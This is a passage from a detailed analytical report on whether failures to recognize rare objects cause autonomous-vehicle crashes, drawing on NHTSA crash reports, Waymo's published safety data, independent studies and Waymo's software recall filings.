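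For these reasons the true share is probably well below 8 percent of all reported crashes. It could still be higher, because the 8 percent leaves out animals, which NHTSA's coding groups with pedestrians. It also leaves out cases in which an automated vehicle stopped abruptly for something it couldn't identify and was hit by the car behind, since these would appear as ordinary rear-end crashes. Such cases appear to be limited, because in Wiacek's data only about one in eight of the automated vehicles hit from behind was slowing down at the time, and some of those were presumably slowing for good reason.

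### What the vehicles ran into

Espeland sorted the 127 forward impacts with the system engaged by the object involved. The presentation gives percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Object | No safety driver | Safety driver present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris on the road | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Speed bump or other undercarriage impact | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Chain, cable or rope | 13 | 2 | 15 |
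| Animal | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Automatic gate arm | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Pedestrian | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Parked vehicle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Other stationary objects | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| **All** | **106** | **21** | **127** |

This is the most useful published breakdown for judging how often rare objects cause failures. Debris is the largest named group, at 20 percent of the forward impacts. Speed bumps, a common road feature, come next. A vehicle that scrapes its underside on one may have failed to detect it, misjudged its height, or taken it too fast.

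Which of these groups count as rare is a matter of judgment. Debris and animals have the strongest claim. Chains are familiar to any driver, but a chain strung across a driving path is an unusual sight for software trained mostly on streets. The "other" group could contain anything from lampposts to sofas. The estimate depends on where one draws the line:

| Objects counted as rare | Crashes | Share of all 1,305 crashes | Share of the 148 in which the automated vehicle did the striking |
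|---|---|---|---|
| Debris and animals | 38 | 2.9% | 26% |
| The same, plus chains, cables and ropes | 53 | 4.1% | 36% |
| The same, plus all other stationary objects | 86 | 6.6% | 58% |

Every row assumes that the software recognized none of the objects, which is unlikely. An animal can run out from behind a parked car, and a vehicle may drive over a small piece of debris because its planning software calculated that swerving would be worse. On the narrowest reading, failures to recognize debris and animals caused between zero and 3 percent of all reported crashes, but they could account for up to a quarter of the much smaller set in which the automated vehicle struck something rather than being struck.

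In one crash narrative that Espeland quotes, the front of the vehicle hit a piece of debris in its lane. The debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the vehicle drove on. In another, the vehicle touched a hanging chain that closed off part of a parking lot. Neither account records whether the software had detected the object.

### Eight reports in detail

Individual reports sometimes contain clues that a label like "gate" or "debris" leaves out. The following eight reports, all filed by Waymo, are not a random sample. Four come from NHTSA's current data files, which begin in June 2025, and four from its archive.

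| Object struck | Reports | Place and date |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gate, opening or closing | 4 | Phoenix, October 2023; Tempe, November 2023; Scottsdale, January 2024; Atlanta, November 2025 |
| Gate arm | 1 | Atlanta, April 2025 |
| Trash can | 1 | Mesa, January 2026 |
| Fallen utility line | 1 | San Francisco, December 2025 |
| Traffic cone and fire hydrant | 1 | New Orleans, September 2026 |

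The utility line crash is the best candidate for a failure to recognize a rare object. According to Platform Aeronaut's online copy of the federal filing, *Report 30270-13514*, the line was hanging in the travel lane when the front of the vehicle hit it. A thin cable at bumper or windshield height is hard to detect and seldom seen on the road. The trash can was also in an unusual place, but the short time to react may have been the bigger problem. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13565*, an SUV in the next lane hit the can first and sent it rolling across the road while the Waymo vehicle was traveling at 65 miles per hour, so the Waymo might still have hit the can even if its software had identified it instantly.

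Most of the gate reports look more like errors of prediction or planning. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13090* describes a vehicle in Atlanta in November 2025 that stopped for a closed gate, so it had evidently detected something there. It then crept forward as the gate began to swing toward it. Three Arizona reports, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6561*, *Report 30270-6854* and *Report 30270-7058*, describe gates that were closing as the vehicle went through, with contact at its side or rear. These vehicles may have failed to detect the gates, but it seems at least as likely that they misjudged how soon the gates would close. The gate arm in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10561* had just risen to let the car ahead through.

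In 2024, NHTSA cited the Phoenix report when it opened an investigation into how Waymo's system avoids stationary and "semi-stationary" objects, a category that would include a moving gate.

The New Orleans crash is the hardest to classify. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which The Machine Record reproduces, the vehicle was driving itself late at night along a street with degraded pavement, narrowed by parked cars and by debris along both curbs. It moved left around the debris. The test driver then took over and continued toward the curb, where the vehicle hit a traffic cone and a fire hydrant. The driver went to the hospital with alleged minor injuries.

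The vehicle struck a hydrant, which is ordinary street furniture, but debris brought on the crash. The software had apparently recognized the debris, since it was steering around it, so the crash was not a failure to recognize the debris. It is impossible to tell from the report whether the software had also detected the hydrant and would have stopped or steered away in time. The driver may have intervened because the vehicle was heading for the curb, or may have turned a safe maneuver into a crash. Wiacek's method would separate this case from those with the system engaged at impact, but a count based on the 30-second rule alone would include it.

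### An independent reading of the narratives

NHTSA's analysts coded the type of crash but did not judge which vehicle was responsible. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) coded crash type and judged responsibility in *Rise of the machines*, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, published in July 2026. They began with 1,692 federal records for July 2021 to December 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents. Many records were updates of earlier reports. Others were duplicates, because both General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had to report each Cruise crash, and both Waymo and the contractor that employed its test drivers had to report crashes during supervised driving.

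The three researchers then read the narratives and accepted a coding when two of them agreed, settling the rest by discussion. They excluded incidents off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those they didn't consider crashes. They also dropped two with inadequate narratives, leaving 736. The automated vehicle did the striking in 68 of these, or 9 percent. The researchers judged it the primary contributor in 52 (7 percent) and possibly the primary contributor in another 25.

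Only nine of the 736 crashes, or 1.2 percent, were collisions with a fixed object. This is lower than NHTSA's figure of 10 percent for forward impacts because the two studies count different things. Teoh and colleagues put pedestrian collisions in a separate group. More importantly, they excluded 76 incidents as "not a crash"; their examples are running over small road debris and being hit by a parking gate arm. They also excluded 88 incidents that happened off public roads, in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways, where gates and chains are common. (Some incidents fell into both groups.) These exclusions removed many of the events most relevant to the rare-object question.

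That choice suited the researchers' purpose of comparing automated vehicles with human drivers, who don't report a scrape from a gate arm. Teoh and colleagues judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes, and only two of those 159 were collisions with a fixed object, so most of the objects in NHTSA's forward impacts probably did little damage. Rare objects probably account for a smaller share of crashes serious enough for a police report than the figures above suggest, although two cases are too few for a reliable percentage.

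Judging which vehicle was the primary contributor to a crash comes closer to assigning a cause than NHTSA's crash types do, but it doesn't explain why that vehicle failed. A robotaxi that turned in front of an oncoming car would be the primary contributor whether it had failed to detect the car, misjudged the car's speed, or perceived both correctly and turned anyway.

### What the reports leave out

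Companies write the narratives and often have to file them before they know what happened. NHTSA warns that a company must report a crash even if it hasn't verified the information or doesn't agree with it. If the company later learns new facts, it must update certain fields, but NHTSA's order doesn't require it to look for them. If an engineer replays the sensor logs a month after a crash and discovers that the software never detected the object, the public report may not include that finding.

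Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three fields of a report as confidential business information: the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim, so a redaction shows only that the company asked for one. The agency also removes details that could identify people, such as exact dates and street names. This helps explain why Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly every narrative they read, but some companies had redacted the entire text. If such a report gives the object struck as "Other, see Narrative", the public record contains no description of the object.

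The reports also come from very few companies. Waymo accounted for 66 percent of the 736 crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues, and Cruise, which ended driverless operations in October 2023, accounted for another 19 percent. The shares above mostly describe Waymo's vehicles on city streets and reflect the mix of debris, gates and chains found there. Trucks on rural freeways would encounter different objects at much higher speeds.

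The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the data can't show how often vehicles encounter rare objects, only how often those encounters end in a reportable crash. The data also omit near misses, such as when the software fails to detect a ladder but the car happens to pass beside it or a test driver brakes in time. These reports alone are therefore not enough to calculate the failure rate per rare encounter.

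Reading every narrative will also become harder. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 filing about the order, estimates that companies will report about 5,425 ADS crashes a year, more than three times as many as Wiacek's team coded for all of 2021 to 2025. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable and recommend that NHTSA add a standard field for crash type, record who or what was driving immediately before impact, collect mileage and prohibit the redaction of entire narratives. None of these changes would record which software function failed. In 2026, NHTSA considered 14 public comments on the order and decided to keep it unchanged.

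## What developers publish about their own crashes

Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so they can't show how often automated vehicles crash per mile. Waymo publishes both its mileage and its crash counts, and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers for each crash type. A crash into an object the software missed would most likely be counted as a single-vehicle crash. Waymo's vehicles have had very few single-vehicle crashes with injuries, which is probably the best evidence in any developer's data that rare objects cause few serious crashes.

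### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo (2026) announced its newest data on September 24, 2026. They cover 271.3 million "rider-only" miles (without a human driver) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. That works out to about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82 percent. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent, and those with a serious injury or death 95 percent less frequent. The counts include every crash of each type involving a Waymo vehicle, moving or stopped, regardless of fault.

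Waymo also divides the crashes by type. The "expected" columns show how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crash type | Injury crashes, expected | Injury crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes, expected | Airbag crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Between vehicles, lateral | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
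| Between vehicles, head-on | Not listed | Not listed | 13 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | Not listed | Not listed |
| **Single vehicle** | **72** | **2** | **54** | **0** |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Secondary crash (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | Not listed | Not listed |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

(Waymo's injury crashes in the table add up to 167, not 182. Head-on crashes, which the injury chart leaves out, probably make up most of the difference.)

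Single-vehicle crashes account for about 1 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 7 percent for human drivers. An earlier version of the page, covering 220.6 million miles through March 2026, listed two single-vehicle injury crashes and none with an airbag deployment. Neither count rose over the next 51 million miles.

With only two crashes, the estimated reduction is uncertain. Waymo calculates its 95 percent confidence intervals by assuming that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. Under that model, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average from 0.24 to 7.2. If the human figure of 72 is exact, that range corresponds to a reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes of between 90 and 99.7 percent. The differences for head-on and secondary crashes with airbags are not statistically significant.

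The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers. The first, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles and found an injury-crash rate 80 percent below the human rate. The second, Kusano and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and introduced a breakdown by 11 crash types. Waymo's rate was furthest below the human rate for crashes between vehicles at intersections, and it was also significantly lower for single-vehicle injury crashes.

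Outside researchers have reached a similar overall result. Teoh and colleagues at the insurance institute looked at crashes they judged likely to be reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

### How a crash is assigned to a type

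Waymo draws the crashes in its comparison with human drivers from reports to NHTSA. It first removes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle and those in which its vehicle was parked in a valid space. Police data also leave out such vehicles, so counting them only for Waymo would make its record look worse by comparison.

Waymo then determines how severe the crash was. It counts the crash as an injury crash if the report alleges any injury. It also checks video for airbag deployments and relies on police reports for serious injuries.

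The crash type depends on who or what was involved and how they collided. Waymo took its 11 types from classifications developed for crashes involving human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis, used a similar federal scheme and published the coding rules in full. The coder looks only at the first harmful event. A crash is single-vehicle if the vehicle leaves the road or hits a fixed object and no other road user is involved. Jang's scheme groups animals with pedestrians, so a collision with a loose horse would not count as a single-vehicle crash.

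Waymo divides the count by its mileage and compares the resulting rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police.

None of these steps uses the software's record of what it detected. If a robotaxi hits a fallen branch, the crash is classified as single-vehicle whether the software failed to detect the branch or planned a path too close to it. If the car instead swerved at the last moment and scraped a vehicle in the next lane, the crash would be classified as lateral, even if it began with the same failure to detect the branch.

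A lower rate for a crash type therefore shows that such crashes are less common than among human drivers, but not which software function failed in the ones that remain. It may not show that the software is better at recognizing objects, because human drivers also leave the road when they are drunk, asleep or speeding. An automated system could avoid most of those crashes without being any better at identifying an object such as a mattress.

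### Early accounts from Waymo and Cruise

Waymo's earliest detailed account was more informative in one respect, because it also counted simulated crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with trained operators behind the wheel, plus a much smaller number of driverless miles. It lists 47 contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 came from simulations that Waymo ran after an operator took over.

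The Waymo vehicle rear-ended another vehicle in only one of the 47 events, and that one was simulated. Another driver had cut in and immediately braked, leaving too little space. The paper lists no real or simulated collision with a fixed object.

This is better evidence about missed objects than real crashes alone, since an attentive operator would usually brake before the car hit anything. However, a simulated car can only hit objects in the reconstructed scene. If the software failed to detect a piece of debris and nobody added it afterward, the simulation would show no collision. Schwall and colleagues also noted that severe crashes are much rarer than minor ones, so 6.1 million miles could reveal moderate to large differences only in the less severe categories.

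Waymo (2023) reported that its first million rider-only miles included two collisions serious enough for a police report. It argued that a fair comparison with human drivers should use only crashes that people would typically report, which excludes most scrapes with small objects.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, published collision figures for a million driverless miles in April 2023. It said its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 92 percent fewer in which the Cruise car was the "primary contributor." These figures don't separate missed objects from other errors.

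An independent comparison was less favorable to Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage and crash data from San Francisco, covering about 1 million driverless miles by Waymo and 750,000 by Cruise. Cruise's driverless crash rate was higher than Waymo's. The study's crash counts by type depend on its labels, because it counted collisions with scooters and bicycles as "multiple vehicle" crashes but put those with pedestrians in a separate category.

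Cruise's record ended soon after its announcement. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Counting only the crashes a company attributes to its system

Cruise's "primary contributor" figure included only crashes that Cruise believed its own vehicle had mainly caused. Waymo doesn't publish such a count for its fleet. It says that fault is a legal question, and its comparisons include crashes regardless of who caused them.

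Other developers have used narrower counts. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, told investors in 2025 that its trucks had driven more than 100,000 driverless miles without a collision attributed to its system. Tesla's published safety figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, include a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, regardless of blame. None of these figures show which software function failed or what object was involved.

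A count of only the crashes that a company attributes to its automated vehicles could miss failures to recognize rare objects. If a mattress falls off a truck and an automated vehicle hits it, the company could reasonably attribute the crash to whoever failed to tie the mattress down, even though the vehicle may also have failed to recognize it. The crash would then be left out of both the number of rare-object failures and the total number of crashes, so the calculated share of rare-object failures could be too low.

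The wording of crash reports can also shift the blame. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the narratives that companies file with NHTSA and decide which vehicle struck the other. Jang told the model to consider only the geometry of the contact. The reports' separate data on the point of contact indicated that the automated vehicle struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven of them. Jang attributes the gap to how the companies framed events, so the paper's main estimate of who hits whom uses the contact data instead of the narratives.

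Insurance claims can help establish who should pay for a crash without relying on the developer's own judgment. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. However, insurers have little reason to record whether the software missed an object or misjudged its path.

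Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most companies. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS counted 89 likely police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the others combined. It had mileage only for Waymo, so it couldn't calculate a rate for the rest. Baidu's Apollo Go drives mainly in China, where NHTSA's reporting order doesn't apply.

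### Do few single-vehicle crashes mean few rare-object crashes?

A vehicle that fails to detect a mattress, a fallen tree or a hanging cable will often hit only that object, which makes it a single-vehicle crash. Waymo's vehicles had only two single-vehicle injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. This could mean that unrecognized rare objects cause almost none of Waymo's crashes, but the count alone doesn't establish that.

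For serious crashes on city streets, the data support much of this argument. Only two of about 182 injury crashes (1.1 percent) involved a single vehicle, and allowing for chance, the true share could be as high as about 4 percent. None of the roughly 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed involved only one vehicle, which gives a similar upper limit. These limits cover all single-vehicle crashes, including any with ordinary poles or curbs, so the share caused by rare objects is probably smaller.

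Jang's analysis suggests that the pattern extends beyond Waymo's own accounting. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA and compares the mix of crash types with a national sample of police-reported human crashes from 2021 to 2024, which can be done without mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human crashes across the several definitions of a reportable crash that Jang tested.

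This result is still mostly about Waymo. Waymo and Cruise, the two companies with the most driverless crashes, filled in the federal form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Counting only crashes marked "None" gives 455 from Waymo and one from another company. Including those with remote operators brings the total to 576, of which Waymo accounts for 79 percent.

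Single-vehicle injury crashes may look artificially rare because many robotaxis have nobody inside. In Jang's data, 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, and an empty car that hits a pole will usually injure no one. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the vehicle, but in a single-vehicle crash there may be nobody else to injure. Its stronger reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and it had no single-vehicle airbag crashes when 54 were expected. Even if empty cars had hidden half of the injury crashes, the count would rise only from two to four, still 94 percent below the human figure.

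A bigger problem is that most collisions with objects are too minor to appear in these comparisons. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mile per hour. In the release notes for the data, Waymo (2025) mentions three collisions with small animals that fell below this limit. The injury and airbag figures could be correct and still leave out most of the collisions with debris, chains and gates in the federal reports.

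Waymo also used to compare minor crashes, but stopped after NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025. No human crash data follow the new rules, and Waymo said this made a comparison with human drivers impossible, though it acknowledged that the rules may be useful for finding problems. It had also considered the human figures for minor crashes the least reliable of its benchmarks. The decision is defensible, but it removed the comparison most likely to include collisions with rare objects. Anyone can still download a list of the crashes and match it to NHTSA's reports.

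Jang's analysis also leaves out some of these events. Like Teoh and colleagues, Jang excludes incidents in parking lots (222) and, in a later step, those judged "not a crash", which can include contact with road debris. Of the 2,653 incidents outside parking lots with a usable narrative, 59 (about 2 percent) are recorded as collisions with a fixed object, pole or tree. Many collisions with debris may be missing from the 59 because the federal form has no entry for debris.

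Crashes classified under other types may also involve failures to recognize an object. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of Waymo's 182 injury crashes. Jang's contact data suggest that other drivers caused most of the impacts in crashes like these. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

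Jang considered whether abrupt braking had affected the result and found no sign that it had, since driverless vehicles were stationary in 52 percent of their rear-end crashes and human-driven ones in 65 percent. This isn't a very strong test because it doesn't show why a vehicle had slowed or stopped, so a car that braked for a plastic bag would look the same as one waiting at a red light.

### Roads, weather and remote help

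Waymo's comparison also provides little information about places and conditions where its cars seldom drive. The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. A ladder lying across a lane is much more dangerous at 65 miles per hour than at 25, so the low number of single-vehicle crashes can't be assumed to hold on freeways. The cities in the data also get little or no snow. Waymo matches its human benchmark to the same areas, which makes the crash rates fairer to compare but doesn't show how the software would handle a snow-covered object.

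Remote assistance can also keep recognition failures out of the crash data. When a Waymo vehicle meets a challenging or uncommon situation, it can ask a human agent for more information about its surroundings. Waymo says an independent audit found that its program follows industry best practices and that the vehicles are still autonomous. It makes sense to include the benefit of this help when judging the safety of the whole service. But if an agent prevents a crash by explaining that the strange shape ahead is an overturned trailer, the crash data won't show that the software failed to recognize a rare object.

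Waymo also argues that its low crash rates show its vehicles can handle the situations human drivers face. Its examples are a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked car and a vehicle that runs a red light, which it says happen regularly at its scale. A low crash rate is good evidence that the vehicles can handle situations they encounter this often, but much weaker evidence that they can handle any particular rare object, which the fleet may have encountered only a few times.

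## What recall filings give as the cause

A company that recalls its driving software has to tell NHTSA what the defect was, so recall reports come closer to giving a cause than federal crash reports do. Companies sometimes describe the defect as a problem with prediction, perception or the vehicle's response. Waymo has filed at least eight such software recalls since 2024. It gave a failure to recognize something as a possible or partial cause in four of them, and as the only cause in none.

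### What a recall report contains

Under Part 573 of the US vehicle safety regulations, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA. The form has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect, the safety risk, the cause, a chronology and the remedy.

Waymo didn't state a cause in the field for it in six recall reports. The field reads "NR", for "not reported", in the three reports from February 2024 to May 2025, and is blank in the next three. The causes discussed here therefore come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects, its chronologies and the changes it made as a remedy.

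A robotaxi recall is usually a software update. Waymo owns all its vehicles and can update them without calling them in. For five of its first six recall reports, it had finished the update before the report's date. The number of vehicles in a recall is the number running the affected software, so it doesn't show how often anything went wrong. That number rose from 444 in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026, mostly because the fleet grew.

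Recalls are also a selected sample of failures. A company files one when it decides that a behavior amounts to a safety defect, sometimes after pressure from NHTSA, and problems it fixes in routine updates don't appear in the filings. Rare objects may be underrepresented because, if a car hits one strange object once, there may be no general behavior for the company to describe or correct. But two of Waymo's recalls were each based on a single event, so a failure doesn't have to recur to lead to a recall. It's hard to say whether recall filings understate or overstate the share of failures caused by rare objects.

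### A towed pickup and a utility pole

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle along a shared center turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle came up from behind in that next lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

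Waymo attributes the collisions to its software's prediction of the pickup's motion, which may have been wrong because the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned. The turned wheels held the pickup at an angle and kept it from following directly behind the tow truck. Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates before deciding to file. It described the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles as "exceptionally low".

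The towed pickup is the clearest case of a rare object in Waymo's recalls, but the company attributes the failure to prediction. If the software detected a pickup but missed that another vehicle was pulling it, it had one of the object's properties wrong, and the error began in recognition. Waymo doesn't say whether that happened.

The utility pole recall has the opposite pattern, with an ordinary object and a failure that lay at least partly in perception. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo vehicle without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

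- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- No other object near the pole would have made the vehicle steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car can drive through a pile of leaves but not into a brick wall. The software must have detected the pole to score it, but it badly underestimated the danger of hitting it, which still counts as a recognition failure.

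Waymo's remedy changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges to the map. The map change alone might have kept the car away from the pole even if the score had stayed wrong, which is one reason not to treat perception as the only cause.

### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

NHTSA opened an investigation on May 13, 2024, after reports of Waymo vehicles hitting stationary and "semi-stationary" objects. Ten days later it asked the company about seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

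In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributes these collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. Waymo doesn't give the number of collisions for each cause. Read literally, both explanations imply that the software detected something, perhaps late or with the wrong shape.

Detection seems the more likely problem with chains, because they are thin and hang across an otherwise open path. Gates are large, and the federal crash reports suggest that the cars more often misjudged how a gate would move. The 16 collisions probably include both kinds of failure, but Waymo's wording fits any number of recognition failures from none to 16.

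Waymo told NHTSA that its safety process had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement, and that it was working on software updates when the investigation began. The final update reached the whole fleet by December 26, 2024, more than four months before the recall. Without the investigation, the public might never have learned of the defect. Waymo said the update made such collisions much less likely, but both of the Atlanta gate collisions in the federal reports happened after it.

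### School buses

Waymo designed its software to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

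NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles. In the first event Waymo identified, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then proceeded too early. That event led to no citation, but Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behavior and no collisions.

Waymo describes a problem with prediction and planning, not recognition, since the cars were stopped or stopping for the buses. The changed prediction method produced a wrong conclusion, and the planning software gave it too much weight. Waymo's remedy was to make the planning software prioritize staying put for a school bus over getting out of its way.

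The remedy may not have been enough. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed at least five further violations after Waymo had assured it of a software fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

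A recall report may not give a full account of causes. Waymo's engineers found the defect while studying an increase in how often its cars passed school buses, which implies that some cars were already doing so before the August release, presumably for other reasons. NHTSA, in its earlier investigation of the same problem, asked about a wider range of behavior than the recall describes, including cars that pass a bus just as its stop arm begins to extend. A car that does this may have failed to recognize the signal in time, which would be a different failure from the one Waymo reported.

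### Flood water

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this one event. According to the defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a vehicle that detects such water on a faster road "may slow but not stop."

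Among Waymo's recalls, this is the clearest case of the software detecting an unusual situation but responding wrongly. It belongs with planning errors because Waymo attributes the failure to the response. One could argue instead that the software misjudged the water's depth, since it only suspected the water was impassable when it should have known.

Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive in weather that might flood faster roads. That restriction works whichever function failed, so it doesn't help show which one did. The company was still developing a permanent fix when it filed, and NHTSA required it to send an amended report describing the remedy.

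### Freeway work zones and closed lanes

The strongest evidence in the recalls of recognition failures comes from freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 occasions when Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones.

Six of these happened in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19. Waymo says its cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone.

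Those two words make it almost impossible to tell from the filing which of the seven events were recognition failures and which were planning failures. They may reflect real uncertainty, because a car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid something else could have missed the cones, or detected them and ranked them as the lesser danger. The remedy addresses both possibilities by improving the recognition of freeway construction zones and giving them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when the system detects that the car may be in one.

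To passengers, such an event can seem much stranger than a missed sign. One rider said the car "blasted through cones" and sped up while police chased it, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The outlet's count of six recalls matches the filings described so far.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips after the May events and began to resume them on June 25, while the updated software was still reaching the fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. None of the eleven led to a collision or an injury. The last three happened after Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes.

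Waymo filed a new recall, 26E-086, covering 4,488 vehicles on November 19. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins credits these words to California's DMV but links them to the recall notice. If they come from the notice, improper recognition is again one of two stated causes. At the end of November, Waymo had no remedy except keeping the vehicles off freeways.

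Earlier that month, the California DMV had barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country.

Whether work zones count as rare is debatable. Human drivers encounter them regularly, and cones and signs are familiar objects. But a closure is unusual for any one stretch of freeway, and it means the road no longer matches the software's map. Waymo's collection of long-tail driving scenes includes construction zones. A closed lane is probably best described as an unusual arrangement of ordinary objects.

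An encounter on Interstate 280 on November 6 shows why such cases are hard to classify. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes California Highway Patrol officers holding back traffic so that others could clear debris from the road. A Waymo vehicle edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. The debris was clearly a rare object, but it had nothing to do with the car's mistake. The patrol cars were in plain view, and the car may have detected them correctly without recognizing that, together, they were blocking traffic.

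Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that this is the hard part of driving for robotaxis, because police can suspend the usual rules and drivers then have to work out what to do from context. This reading of the November events is reasonable, and it describes a rare situation more than a rare object.

### Officers directing traffic by hand

Waymo's second recall of November 19 concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo vehicle obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on November 6, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

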